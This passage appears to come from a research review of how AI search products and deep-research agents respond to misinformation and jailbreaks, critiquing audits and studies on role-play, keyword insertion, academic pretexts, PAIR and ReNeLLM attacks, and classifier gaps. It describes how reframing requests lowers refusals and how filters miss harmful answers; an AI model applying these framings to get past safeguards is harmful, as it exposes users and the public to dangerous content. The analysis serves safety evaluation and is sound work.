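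Later audits are also hard to compare. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, but that audit used ten new claims. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) reported a "fail rate" of 40%, which included both false answers and non-responses, so it isn't comparable to the 35% for August.

Critics have objected that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users do arrive with assumptions or bad intentions, and that a useful test has to include them. That is a good reason to use such prompts, but not to average them with neutral ones. An overall rate gives each prompt type equal weight, while the mix among real users is unknown and probably includes far fewer malicious requests. Le Chat's overall rate of 50% in English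 averages results that include 10% for innocent prompts and 80% for malign ones, and few users would have a 50% chance of getting a false answer.

The scoring also affects the rates, because NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation whether it repeats the false claim authoritatively or with only a caveat urging caution. This makes sense for a news article that someone might copy without the caveat, but a test of fictional framing would need to count falsehoods stated confidently separately from those given with a caveat.

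NewsGuard takes the claims from its own database and uses them in tests while they are still spreading. This makes the test difficult, because few reliable pages may exist yet. It also makes the test hard to repeat, and NewsGuard acknowledges that later tests will often give different results as corrections appear online and companies update their products. It has given researchers fresh claims and prompts on request, but these can't be used to reproduce earlier results.

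Whether an AI search product repeats a falsehood can depend on when it is asked. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that, before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate when NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the allegation, the products cited the fact-checks. Google and Microsoft said their systems had updated as new reporting became available.

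### Election and health claims in 2026

No published test from 2026 appears to have used role-play to get election or health falsehoods from a current search product. Several groups tested election answers before the midterms, but with ordinary or leading questions. For health claims, the closest evidence is still the older work by Menz and colleagues and by Hussain and colleagues.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran the most detailed election test for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. In June 2026 they put 2,400 prompts about ten US states, in English and Spanish, to six models with web search enabled. A quarter of the prompts were leading questions about disputed subjects such as voting machines and voting by noncitizens. In English, no model affirmed the false claim in more than 2 of 50 answers (4%). Two models gave ambiguous answers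 more often: Meta's Muse Spark to 22% of these questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18%.

The six models did worse on ordinary questions about how to vote, with 12% of their English answers outdated or inaccurate. One likely reason is that journalists and officials have debunked the famous claims about election fraud many times, while the correct deadline for a particular state may appear on only a few pages and change between elections. A fictional story about a famous conspiracy theory would therefore lead a search product to many corrections, but a story about a local deadline might not.

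The rate of affirmation was lower than the 24% to 33% that Lin and Blachez found a month later, but the two studies tested different kinds of claims. De la Fuente and colleagues used recurring claims about US elections, while the NewsGuard tests used recent claims from foreign propaganda, many of them about events with little independent coverage. The scoring also differed. De la Fuente and colleagues put ambiguous answers in a separate category, and they used a language model to assign the categories, with people checking 5% of them.

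NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported results between these two. Journalists worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false claims that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots corrected the claims about three-quarters of the time on average. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse but still challenged the claims more than half the time. Traditional search results left false claims unchallenged more often than chatbots but less often than the summaries. A result for a chat assistant may therefore overstate how well the summary box that many people see first handles false claims.

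Testers also disagree about whether results from an API apply to the product. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models and warn that the API versions may lack the instructions and filters of the public ones. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate, and that Claude was among the worst performers. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the group had used the API for part of its research. The group said that its comparison of the API with Claude's website had given similar results.

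Products that answer plain questions with similar accuracy could still respond differently to role-play. A filter designed to catch manipulation might have no effect on a voter's question about a deadline but still block a request to write false news in character. In 2023, Copilot refused to write articles that ChatGPT wrote using the same underlying model, which shows how much a product's own safeguards can change its responses.

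De la Fuente and colleagues sent each prompt in a new conversation, whereas a user can develop a character over many messages. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, did test persistence and found that leading chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about vote rigging even when users repeatedly insisted on them, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. But an insistent user is asking the chatbot to agree with the claim, which role-play doesn't require. A chatbot can write a novelist's speech for a character who thinks the machines were rigged and still reject the claim whenever the user asks about it directly.

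## How often does framing draw harmful pages or reports from search systems?

Researchers have tested framing on search systems more directly for harmful content than for falsehoods. Two studies from October 2025 stand out, one on the pages cited in short answers and the other on long reports by a deep research agent. Both found high success rates, but neither shows how much the framing contributed.

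### Role-play and harmful citations

*CREST-Search* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025), renamed *When Search Goes Wrong* in a February 2026 revision, tested the search versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers sent their queries without standing instructions, so a public product with its own instructions and filters might have behaved differently.

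The researchers tried to make a model cite a harmful page in response to a query that looked harmless. They used three styles of query. Role-play gave the model an identity or scenario, keyword insertion added words that often appear on harmful sites, and exaggeration overstated a claim so that the search would find fringe sources. A language model wrote 100 queries for each style in each of five categories, for a total of 1,500. The researchers ran every query three times and counted a success if either of two automatic detectors flagged the answer or a page it cited.

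| Harmful content | Role-play | Keyword insertion | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 79.3% | 87.1% | 73.5% |
| Hate | 76.1% | 76.5% | 73.2% |
| Self-harm | 81.3% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Sexual | 86.1% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Violence | 80.6% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Average | 80.8% | 81.6% | 78.9% |

Role-play did no better than keyword insertion, which needs no character, story or claimed job. With 500 separate queries, chance could move a rate of 80.8% by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so the differences between the averages mean little. The largest gap between role-play and keyword insertion was 8 points, for harassment, but chance could explain that too, because each figure is based on only 100 queries.

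Role-play did not stand out from the other two styles, as it should have if pretending were the main reason for the success. A simpler explanation is that all three styles led the search engine to similar pages, which the models then cited.

The two Gemini models produced more detected risks on average than the two GPT models, which were harder to attack on hate and self-harm. Ou and colleagues suggest that Google's powerful search engine contributed to this. But the study can't separate the search engine's effect from the model's, and the model that wrote the queries may also have affected the comparison. The researchers built it from Gemini 2.5 Flash but trained it on queries that had worked against GPT-4o's search version.

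### What the 80.8% counts

In 74.7% of detected risks, the answer was harmless and only a cited page was flagged. A page was flagged in 89.3% of cases, which implies that both the page and the answer were flagged in 14.6% and only the answer in 10.7%.

These shares combine the three styles. If role-play followed the same pattern, its 80.8% would include about 60% of queries with a harmless answer and a flagged page, and about 20% with a flagged answer. The 20% is closer than the 80.8% to what a study of a chat model without search would report.

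Some harmful links may not be jailbreaks. The queries generally did not provoke refusals, so role-play had no visible refusal to overcome. Developers may also let a product link to material that they would not let the model write. For example, a detector could flag a news report about online bullying because it quotes an abusive message, even though the report is a reasonable source.

Ou and colleagues do not report checking the detectors against human judgements in the main text or the appendix. One detector was OpenAI's moderation service. The other was a compact version of Llama Guard, which its developers designed for chatbot conversations, not web pages.

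Without human labels, it is unclear whether false alarms make the published rate too high or missed harmful pages make it too low.

A check on a judge model need not be very large to be useful. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues had a person judge 400 answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The person and the model agreed on 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

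### How the queries were selected

Ou and colleagues trained the query writer on queries that had already succeeded. They first had GPT-4o-mini write queries and tested them on GPT-4o's search version. They rewrote the failures for up to ten rounds, then discarded any that still did not work. This left 1,431 successful queries, 556 of them role-play.

To measure the effect of this training, they gave the same task to a model without it. Across all three styles, that model's queries succeeded 31.1% of the time. The rate rose to 49.3% when the model was given a few successful examples, and to 80.5% with the full training. The styles were the same each time, so the model's skill at writing queries made a difference of almost 50 percentage points.

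Someone who simply asks a search product to play a character is more like the untrained writer. Even 31.1% may be too high for that person, because the untrained writer seems to have had several tries. Its queries took an average of 128.5 seconds to produce and test, compared with 49.6 for the trained writer, presumably because more of them failed and needed rewriting.

Queries modelled on successes against an OpenAI product also worked on Google's, so a determined attacker could probably reuse them. The 80.8% figure is therefore better evidence about a practised attacker than about an ordinary user.

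### The missing plain query

Ou and colleagues did not send the same requests without the role-play, so their success rate without it is unknown. They compared their queries with four older sets of harmful prompts, which succeeded between 5.2% and 11.6% of the time. Those prompts were designed for models without search, and most stated their purpose openly. Detectors flagged between 49.9% and 87.9% of them as toxic, compared with 23.6% of the new queries. The two groups differed in subject, wording and how the researchers selected them, as well as in framing.

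The rate at which plain queries lead to flagged pages is missing, but it could be high. Luo, Peng and colleagues found that AI search engines often included malicious web addresses in answers to ordinary queries, though they studied a different kind of harm. Role-play would add about 10 points if plain queries about harassment or violence led to flagged pages 70% of the time, but about 70 points if they did so 10% of the time.

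Nawal and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same web address in a harmful request and a harmless request for a summary, so only the task differed. A similar test of role-play would keep the task the same and change only the character.

### Academic questions for a deep research agent

The second study, *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm*, came from a different group and used a professional pretext. Chen and colleagues ran the agent WebThinker with six models, two from 2024 and four from 2025, on the 313 forbidden questions from StrongREJECT.

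The researchers first gave the agent each question as written, then had QwQ-32B, one of the six models, rewrite the questions in an academic style. They describe the pretext as an instructor needing teaching material for police officers, university students or security staff.

The table shows each result for the plain question first and the pretext second. The judge score is the share of texts that a judge model classified as answers rather than refusals. DeepREJECT runs from 0 to 5 and combines the danger of the question with the usefulness of the answer.

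| Model inside the agent | Reports, out of 313 | Judge score | DeepREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 270 → 313 | 0.42 → 0.95 | 2.31 → 2.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 164 → 285 | 0.20 → 0.75 | 2.13 → 2.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 50 → 86 | 0.43 → 0.88 | 1.99 → 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 267 → 313 | 0.10 → 0.94 | 1.82 → 2.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 153 → 221 | 0.32 → 0.80 | 1.73 → 1.95 |
| DeepResearcher-7B | 159 → 255 | 0.22 → 0.83 | 1.87 → 2.23 |

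The pretext increased the number of reports the agent wrote with every model, and the share of questions that led to a report rose from 57% to 78% across all six. The choice of model mattered at least as much. The DeepSeek model, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, produced fewer reports with the pretext than any other model did without it.

A report does not always answer the question. With Qwen2.5-72B, the agent wrote 267 reports on the plain questions, but the judge score was only 0.10. Many of these reports probably discussed the subject without providing what the question asked for. The pretext raised the number of reports by 17% and the judge score from 0.10 to 0.94.

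Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the agent's research plan with one that had no warnings and more specific search goals. This is tampering with the system more than framing a request, although some commercial products let users edit the plan. Replacing the plan produced fewer reports than the pretext with all six models. With QwQ-32B, the number of reports, the judge score and DeepREJECT were the same as for plain questions, and with Qwen2.5-72B the number of reports fell from 267 to 86.

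### More answers or more harmful answers?

Chen and colleagues write on their project page that academic rewording reduced refusals to near zero, while DeepREJECT scores might fall slightly because the questions looked legitimate. The claim about refusals fits QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which produced a report for every reworded question, but not the distilled DeepSeek model, which produced no report for 227 of the 313.

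The second claim suggests that the pretext increased compliance more than it increased the harm in each report. Testing this is difficult because the metrics disagree. The appendix adds two more, a search for refusal words and Llama Guard. Averaging the results for the six models gives the following picture:

| Measure | Plain questions | Academic pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that led to a report | 57% | 78% |
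| Judge score | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Success by absence of refusal words | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard score | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DeepREJECT | 1.98 | 2.17 |

The pretext tripled the success rate when a judge model scored the responses, but made no difference when success was measured by searching for refusal words. If the Llama Guard score is the share of texts it flagged, the pretext cut harmful output by about 70%.

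DeepREJECT could separate compliance from harm only if it is clear which outputs the average includes. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote only 50 reports on the plain questions, too few for an average of 1.99 if every question without a report scored 0. The researchers may have averaged only the finished reports, or scored other outputs as well.

If they averaged only the reports, then:

total score = number of reports × average score per report

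Across the six models, the number of reports rose by 39%, the average score per report by 10% and the total score by 52%. With QwQ-32B, the agent wrote 16% more reports, but their average score was about 1% lower. On this assumption, the pretext increased compliance more than harm per report, though it increased both for five of the six models.

However, the rewording also affects the score itself, through the danger rating. If academic wording alone lowered that rating from 4 to 3.5, an identical report would score an eighth lower, and the true increase in harm could be larger than 10%.

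It could also be smaller, because some of the questions may really have become safer when they were rewritten. The researchers told the rewriting model to turn each question into a harmless academic one on the same topic. Their published example adds requests about regulation and safety precautions. In the same way, "How do magicians saw a person in half?" might become "What principles do stage illusions rely on, and how do performers protect their assistants?" A good answer to the second question could avoid explaining how the trick is done.

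The researchers filtered the rewritten questions to keep those that still asked for comparably sensitive details, but they do not report how well the filter worked or which version of each question the judge model saw. If the judge saw the rewritten version, QwQ-32B's score of 0.95 shows that the agent answered academic questions, which is what developers built it to do. The score is much stronger evidence of a jailbreak if the judge saw the original.

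The lower Llama Guard scores could mean that the reports became milder, or that academic prose hid the harm from the filter. The filter also gave an odd score of 0.61 to the distilled DeepSeek model working alone on plain questions, even though the judge model counted only 2% of its responses as answers. Chen and colleagues say manual checks confirmed that the reworded reports still served the harmful goals, but they give no figures.

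### How reliable is DeepREJECT?

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separately checked the metric in *SciHazard*. Three doctoral candidates rated the answers to 173 hazardous scientific questions, taking an average of almost an hour and a half per answer. The researchers then compared several automatic metrics with these ratings, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

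DeepREJECT scored 0.41 with one judge model and 0.44 with another. It did better than StrongREJECT (0.28 and 0.21) but much worse than Li and colleagues' new metric (0.77 and 0.75). The comparison favours the new metric because the researchers combined the experts' ratings using the same formula as the metric.

The experts also found harm hard to rate with a single overall score, and their agreement on that score was only 0.57. Agreement was higher when they separately rated how usable an answer was (0.82) and how much danger it added to public knowledge (0.78). QwQ-32B's drop from 2.31 to 2.28 is therefore too small to interpret.

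Li and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant technical steps and fake citations raised DeepREJECT scores. An academic pretext may encourage an agent to write in a more scholarly style, so some of the increase in harm per report could come from style instead of content.

### Medical questions

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two models on 789 medical questions, which a language model had selected as the most harmful in a larger collection. The questions covered subjects such as drug interactions and doses.

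| Model and set-up | Reports, out of 789 | Judge score | DeepREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B alone, plain questions | 0 | 0.77 | 2.03 |
| QwQ-32B in the agent, plain questions | 579 | 0.64 | 2.21 |
| QwQ-32B in the agent, academic pretext | 690 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| DeepResearcher-7B alone, plain questions | 2 | 0.80 | 2.15 |
| DeepResearcher-7B in the agent, plain questions | 582 | 0.62 | 2.02 |
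| DeepResearcher-7B in the agent, academic pretext | 630 | 0.85 | 1.89 |

The pretext again led to more reports and higher judge scores, but DeepREJECT scores fell for both models. If DeepREJECT is an average over reports, its total across all reports rose by 11% for QwQ-32B and by only 1% for DeepResearcher-7B. These results suggest that framing increased compliance more than harm per report.

The models alone answered about four-fifths of the medical questions, by the judge model's count, so the pretext also had less resistance to overcome. The project page describes them as almost never responding, but this is true only of reports, which a model without the agent does not normally write.

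Chen and colleagues suggest that professional wording rarely triggers a refusal. Many of the questions may also be reasonable for a doctor or pharmacist to ask, in which case answering them was not necessarily a failure.

In the main test, QwQ-32B on its own averaged 1.61 on DeepREJECT even though it produced only one report. The medical results help explain this score. QwQ-32B averaged 2.03 on the medical questions with no reports, so the researchers must have scored its ordinary answers too.

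### Commercial agents without a pretext

WebThinker is a research tool, so its refusal rate may not match that of a commercial product. Li and colleagues asked commercial agents hazardous scientific questions without using a jailbreak. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research refused 45.0% of the questions, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro refused 54.2%. Both therefore answered about half, which limits how many more answers a jailbreak could produce.

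Their study also separates compliance from harm more clearly than DeepREJECT does:

average harm per question = share of questions answered × average harm per answer

For o3 Deep Research, this is 0.55 × 2.93, or about 1.61, which matches the published 1.60 apart from rounding. A test of framing could report the same two factors for plain and framed questions to show directly which one changed.

The calculation also shows an error in the results for Gemini Deep Research. The paper reports a refusal rate of 63.1% and harm per answer of 3.01, which imply an average of 1.11 per question, but it gives that average as 1.86. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the agent's refusal rate is uncertain.

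### Was it the pretext or the agent?

Chen and colleagues compared the model alone with the agent, and plain questions with reworded ones, but they tested only three of the four combinations. For QwQ-32B, the judge scores on the 313 questions were:

| | Plain question | Academic pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.10 | Not reported |
| Model in the agent | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Neither the main table nor the appendix gives the score for the model alone with the pretext. If that score were also 0.95, the agent would have contributed nothing to the result. If it were 0.15, the pretext's effect would have depended almost entirely on the agent.

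Rewording a harmful prompt can be enough to avoid a refusal, even without an agent. *Adversarial Reframing* (2026) tested reworded prompts on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without search. Refusals fell from nearly 60% to less than 1% on one set of harmful prompts, and from about 37% and 41% to similarly low levels on two others. These figures count only refusals, so some answers may have been harmless.

Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations in their study of chemistry agents. They used 50 harmful requests and counted a request as successful if at least one of three tries produced a harmful answer. The table shows the results for three of their models, alone and in two of the agents.

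| Model and system | Direct request | Scientific persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 in Biomni | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 in Biomni | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-6-Luna in Biomni | 4% | 8% |

The persona's effect varied by system. It raised the rate of harmful answers by 16 points for GPT-5.5 alone and by 20 points for the same model in Biomni. In DrugAgent, GPT-5.2 already gave harmful answers to most direct requests, and the persona slightly reduced the rate. Each request accounts for 2 points, so the smaller differences come from one to four requests.

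GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, gave few harmful answers in any of the five agents, with rates of 2% to 4% for direct requests and 6% to 10% with the persona. Without an agent, it explicitly refused an average of 46% of direct requests and 27% of those with the persona, so the low rates did not come from frequent refusals. Most of its other responses did not count as harmful, but they may have been incomplete or wrong rather than deliberately safe. Counting every response without a refusal as a jailbreak would have given a success rate of 73% with the persona, while the judge models found harmful answers in an average of 4% of attempts.

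## Does search make the same jailbreak more likely to succeed?

The study of chemistry agents did not isolate the effect of web search. The closest test is in Yan and colleagues' *SearchAttack*, which ran several older jailbreaks on four models, with and without search, as a baseline for its own attack.

### Two older attacks, with search off and on

Two of these jailbreaks partly rely on role-play or fiction. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, receives the reply and a judge's verdict, and tries again. It follows one of three strategies: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. On Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, role-play accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successful jailbreaks.

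*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReNeLLM, a program that rewords a request and then hides it inside another task. The program randomly chooses whether that task is to complete computer code, fill in a table or continue a story. Only the story is fiction, so ReNeLLM is a better guide to disguised requests in general than to role-play, for which PAIR is more useful.

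Yan and colleagues built their own test system with three settings. In the first, the model cannot search. In the second, it writes one query, receives up to five short extracts from web pages, and then answers. In the third, which they call agentic, it can search repeatedly, look up academic papers and open pages, for up to ten steps.

*SearchAttack* used 50 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench, with five attempts at each. Chao and colleagues had selected these 50 because the full collection contains many duplicates. In the paper's February 2026 version, an answer counts as a success if at least two of three judge models agree. The table shows PAIR's success rates. The last column gives the change from no search to agentic search in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

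| Model | No search | Extracts | Agentic search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 42% | 46% | 52% | +10 (−9 to +28) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 36% | 42% | +14 (−5 to +31) |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 28% | 24% | −12 (−29 to +6) |

PAIR seems to work better with search on two models and worse on the third, but all three intervals include zero. Each request accounts for 2 points, so the change on Gemini-3-Flash comes from five requests.

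ReNeLLM's success rate changed more. It rose from 42% to 68% on DeepSeek-V3.2 (26 points, with an interval of 6 to 43) and fell from 58% to 26% on GPT-4o (32 points, with an interval of 13 to 48). It also rose by more than chance would explain on Gemini-3-Flash. On the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, neither attack's success rate changed by more than chance would explain.

The test made eight comparisons (two attacks on four models), so one could easily look significant by chance. The fall on GPT-4o would still be significant after a strict correction for this, but the rise on DeepSeek-V3.2 would not. So in the best-supported change, search made a jailbreak less successful.

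The intervals treat the settings as separate samples, although Yan and colleagues used the same 50 requests in each. A paired analysis could detect smaller effects, but it needs the result for every request. On DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, PAIR succeeded on 14 requests without search and 21 with it. If seven requests succeeded only with search and none only without it, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. If ten succeeded only with search and three only without it, the figure would be about 9%.

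So the PAIR results don't rule out that search makes role-play jailbreaks more or less likely to succeed. A researcher using separate samples would need about 390 requests in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 52%.

Errors by the judge models probably do not explain the larger changes. Two experts checked 100 answers, half of which the judges had counted as successes, and agreed with the judges on 92% and 97% of them. Errors at that rate could not easily produce a 32-point fall unless the judges were much less accurate in one setting than in another.

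### What changed besides search

The test uses the same attack method in each setting, but the prompts may have differed because PAIR revises them in response to the target's replies. The result is therefore more relevant to a persistent attacker, who would also adapt, than to someone who pastes the same role-play into two products.

The agentic setting also changed the model's instructions, which now said to answer only after gathering enough information to address the request comprehensively. That instruction gives the model another reason to comply, whether or not any page it reads is useful, and could account for some of the increase on DeepSeek-V3.2.

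The model may also have had search available but not used it. Yan and colleagues report that the older attacks often failed to trigger a search. A request to fill in a table or continue a story seldom calls for looking anything up. In other cases, they found that search led to more refusals or less detailed answers.

Finally, the test system was not a commercial product. It got its search results from Google through a paid service but lacked the filters that a company might put around a model. The contrast between Copilot and ChatGPT in 2023 showed that a finding about a model may not apply to every product that uses it.

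### Plain requests and disguised ones

The fall on GPT-4o is surprising because the same model became less safe with retrieved text in another test. When An and colleagues asked it plain harmful questions, it gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of them without documents and to 11.4% with only safe paragraphs from Wikipedia. Some models also gave unsafe answers in more categories of harm when they had documents. Llama-3-8B went from 7 of 16 categories to all 16.

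Systems that act on the web show a larger difference. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests as a chat model and 74% as a browser agent, which can click and type on websites. The requests were direct, with no jailbreak. A browser agent does more than a search product, so the increase may not be the same size for search.

One explanation for these results is that search and disguise weaken the same safety behaviour. A chat model strongly resists plain requests, so search can weaken that resistance a lot. Disguising the request already reduces some of the resistance, and the extra text and steps that search adds may interfere with the disguise. The automated jailbreaks that An and colleagues developed without documents mostly failed once documents were present, which fits this explanation. They failed less often on Mistral, which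 had weaker safety behaviour to begin with.

This account does not explain why ReNeLLM succeeded more often with search on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. The experiments with warning pages showed that models differ in how they treat a retrieved page. Yan and colleagues suggest that models also differ in how much they rely on their sources to be safe, but they did not test this directly. A developer can't yet tell from a chat model's resistance to role-play whether search will strengthen or weaken that resistance.

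### A more useful answer

Search may improve the answer a user gets from a successful jailbreak, even if it doesn't make the jailbreak more likely to succeed. With search, a model playing the retired magician can describe a trick that a hobbyist explained last week.

Yan and colleagues tested this with ShadowRisk, a set of questions about recent scams, money laundering and similar activities in China. They drew the questions, and a reference answer for each, from videos posted between May and July 2025. Judge models compared each new answer with the reference on four qualities, including how actionable and how harmful it was. An answer "won" if it beat the reference on average.

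PAIR's win rate on 210 of these questions rose with search on all four models. On GPT-4o it rose from 2% to 13%, an increase of 11 points (interval about 6 to 16). On the AdvBench requests, PAIR had, if anything, been less successful against GPT-4o with search. Many of those requests concern long-established subjects already covered in a model's training data, whereas the ShadowRisk questions concern events after GPT-4o's release.

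A refusal cannot win, so the increase in win rate could come partly from fewer refusals and partly from better answers. The win rate remained low on GPT-4o, where 87% of answers still did not beat the reference. Gemini-3-Flash, released in December 2025, had a higher win rate without search than the older GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, so a model's own knowledge still mattered.

More material did not guarantee accuracy either. In the agentic setting, the older attacks obtained answers with an average of 4.35 checkable claims, and a web search fully supported 62% of those claims. Someone who relied on such an answer would often be using a claim that was wrong or only partly supported. Yan and colleagues also observed that many models cautiously paraphrased their sources instead of combining them into something more useful.

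Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured more clearly what a page contributes, although they used no jailbreak. The table shows how often the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* answered harmful questions correctly. The last column shows their accuracy on a separate set of harmless questions when they had a document containing the answer.

| Model | No articles | Related articles | Article with the answer | Harmless questions, with the answer |
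|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 8.7% | 74.9% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 41.3% | 87.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 18.8% | 90.7% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 12.7% | 41.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 17.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |

Every model was far more accurate when given the article that contained the answer, while related articles mostly did not help. Llama and Phi were much less accurate on harmful questions than on harmless ones, which suggests that their safety behaviour still prevented many answers. Qwen was equally accurate on both, so its safety behaviour prevented few answers once it had the right article. This comparison is only approximate because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty.

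The design favours a large effect. A language model wrote the harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, so the answer was always on a public page. The researchers then gave that page to the model being tested, whereas a real product would have to find it first.

### If the information is already public

These results support two opposing views of the risk. One is that search makes a jailbreak more dangerous, because a jailbroken chat model gives a vague or outdated answer where a search-integrated model gives a current and accurate one. The other is that search adds little, because anyone could have read the page the answer came from. Both are true in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where the answers became much more accurate and the new information came from Wikipedia.

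The disagreement is really about the comparison. For one person and one purpose:

added harm = harm with the jailbroken product − harm with the best alternative

Jailbreak studies usually compare a product to the same model behaving safely or to a model without search, but a user who gets a refusal can open an ordinary search engine.

Suppose 100 apprentices want to learn the sawing trick. After an evening with an ordinary search engine, 40 of them can perform it, and after an evening with the jailbroken product, 50 can. The product adds 10 successes, though a study of the product alone would report 50. Now suppose they want to learn a different trick that no single source fully explains. The search engine might lead to 5 successes and the product to 30. The product would then add 25 successes, more than it did for the first trick, even though fewer apprentices succeed with it.

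Indira Saravanan and Fraser use the public-information argument to defend releasing their questions and answers, saying that the release adds no new knowledge and doesn't make the material meaningfully easier to access. That is reasonable for a research file whose contents are already in an encyclopedia. It is less convincing for a product that millions of people use in ordinary language, because the product exists to make information easier to find and understand.

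The strength of the argument depends on how complete the public pages are. Yan and colleagues examined the pages retrieved during Chinese-language runs of their attack and found little ready-to-use harmful material in most categories. The jailbroken models had combined details from pages that were only indirectly related. If that pattern is common, the individual facts may be public even though the finished answer is not, and a person using a search engine would have to combine the facts themselves.

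The same study also contains opposing evidence. The reference answers in ShadowRisk came from public videos, and most of GPT-4o's answers were no better. For those questions, a person who found the right video would usually have been better off than one who jailbroke the model.

A product can also save time, translate foreign pages and answer follow-up questions. These benefits matter most to a novice, who might not know what to search for. An expert gains less but can spot the product's mistakes. The apprentice might believe the magician's false claim about the trapdoor, although the link to the hobbyist's page would give them a chance to correct it.

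Neither Yan and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured added harm in this sense, because they compared models with other models. Measuring it would require giving two groups of people the same harmless stand-in task, with one group using a search engine and the other using the jailbroken product.

Another argument is that search products can be safer than chat models because a company can block a dangerous query, remove a page from the results or direct the user to official advice. It can do none of these when a model answers from memory. But this benefit comes from the filters, not from search, and many of the filters that check prompts and answers would also work on a chat model. Adding search without the filters makes a product's answers more accurate but doesn't provide the safety benefit.

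The argument that search makes jailbreaks more dangerous is therefore strongest when the subject is recent or the information is scattered over many pages, and weakest when one well-known page gives the whole answer. Harmful requests of both kinds exist, so a single average for the effect of search would not be very informative.

### Who can see the harm

Unlike a chat model, a search product can link to harmful content rather than include it in the answer, as in most of the cases that Ou and colleagues detected. The answer itself may also be harder to judge, because material from an encyclopedia often reads like ordinary educational text.

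Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared accuracy with harmfulness and found that their safety classifiers did not flag some answers that gave the requested information correctly. Many of these answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes. In others, the model said the information was for educational purposes only and then went into detail.

The classifiers also missed different kinds of harm. Across all models and conditions, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud and scams, while Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. For assault, Llama Guard flagged 8.2%, while ShieldGemma flagged 26.0% and WildGuard 23.0%. A company that relied on one classifier could miss nearly all the harmful answers in a category.

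A search product does give developers one advantage, a record of queries and opened pages that a chat model answering from memory doesn't produce. If the magician's answer is vague but the product has just opened three explanations of the sawing trick, developers can see from the record what the user was probably after. A company that examines the record can therefore notice harm that someone reading only the answer might miss.

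### Whether it works a second time

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and found that repeated sampling could produce an unsafe answer after an initial refusal. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, including DeepInception, which places the request inside layers of fiction.

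Extra tries can raise the success rate by more than any effect of search in the PAIR results. In 2023 tests by Ding and colleagues, a single ReNeLLM prompt succeeded on 58.9% of requests to GPT-4. With six prompts per request, at least one succeeded on 96.0%. Yan and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by allowing five attempts in every setting. But one agentic attempt can include ten steps, and each step gives the model another chance to refuse or comply.

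Search adds another source of variation because web pages change. A jailbreak that failed last month could work now because someone has posted a better explanation, even if the model is the same.

Even without search, prompts that work on one model do not always work on another. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4 against other models of the time. The prompts worked on 71% of requests to Vicuna, 44% to Gemini Pro and none to Claude 2. A role-play copied from a chat assistant to a search product may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to search.

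## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

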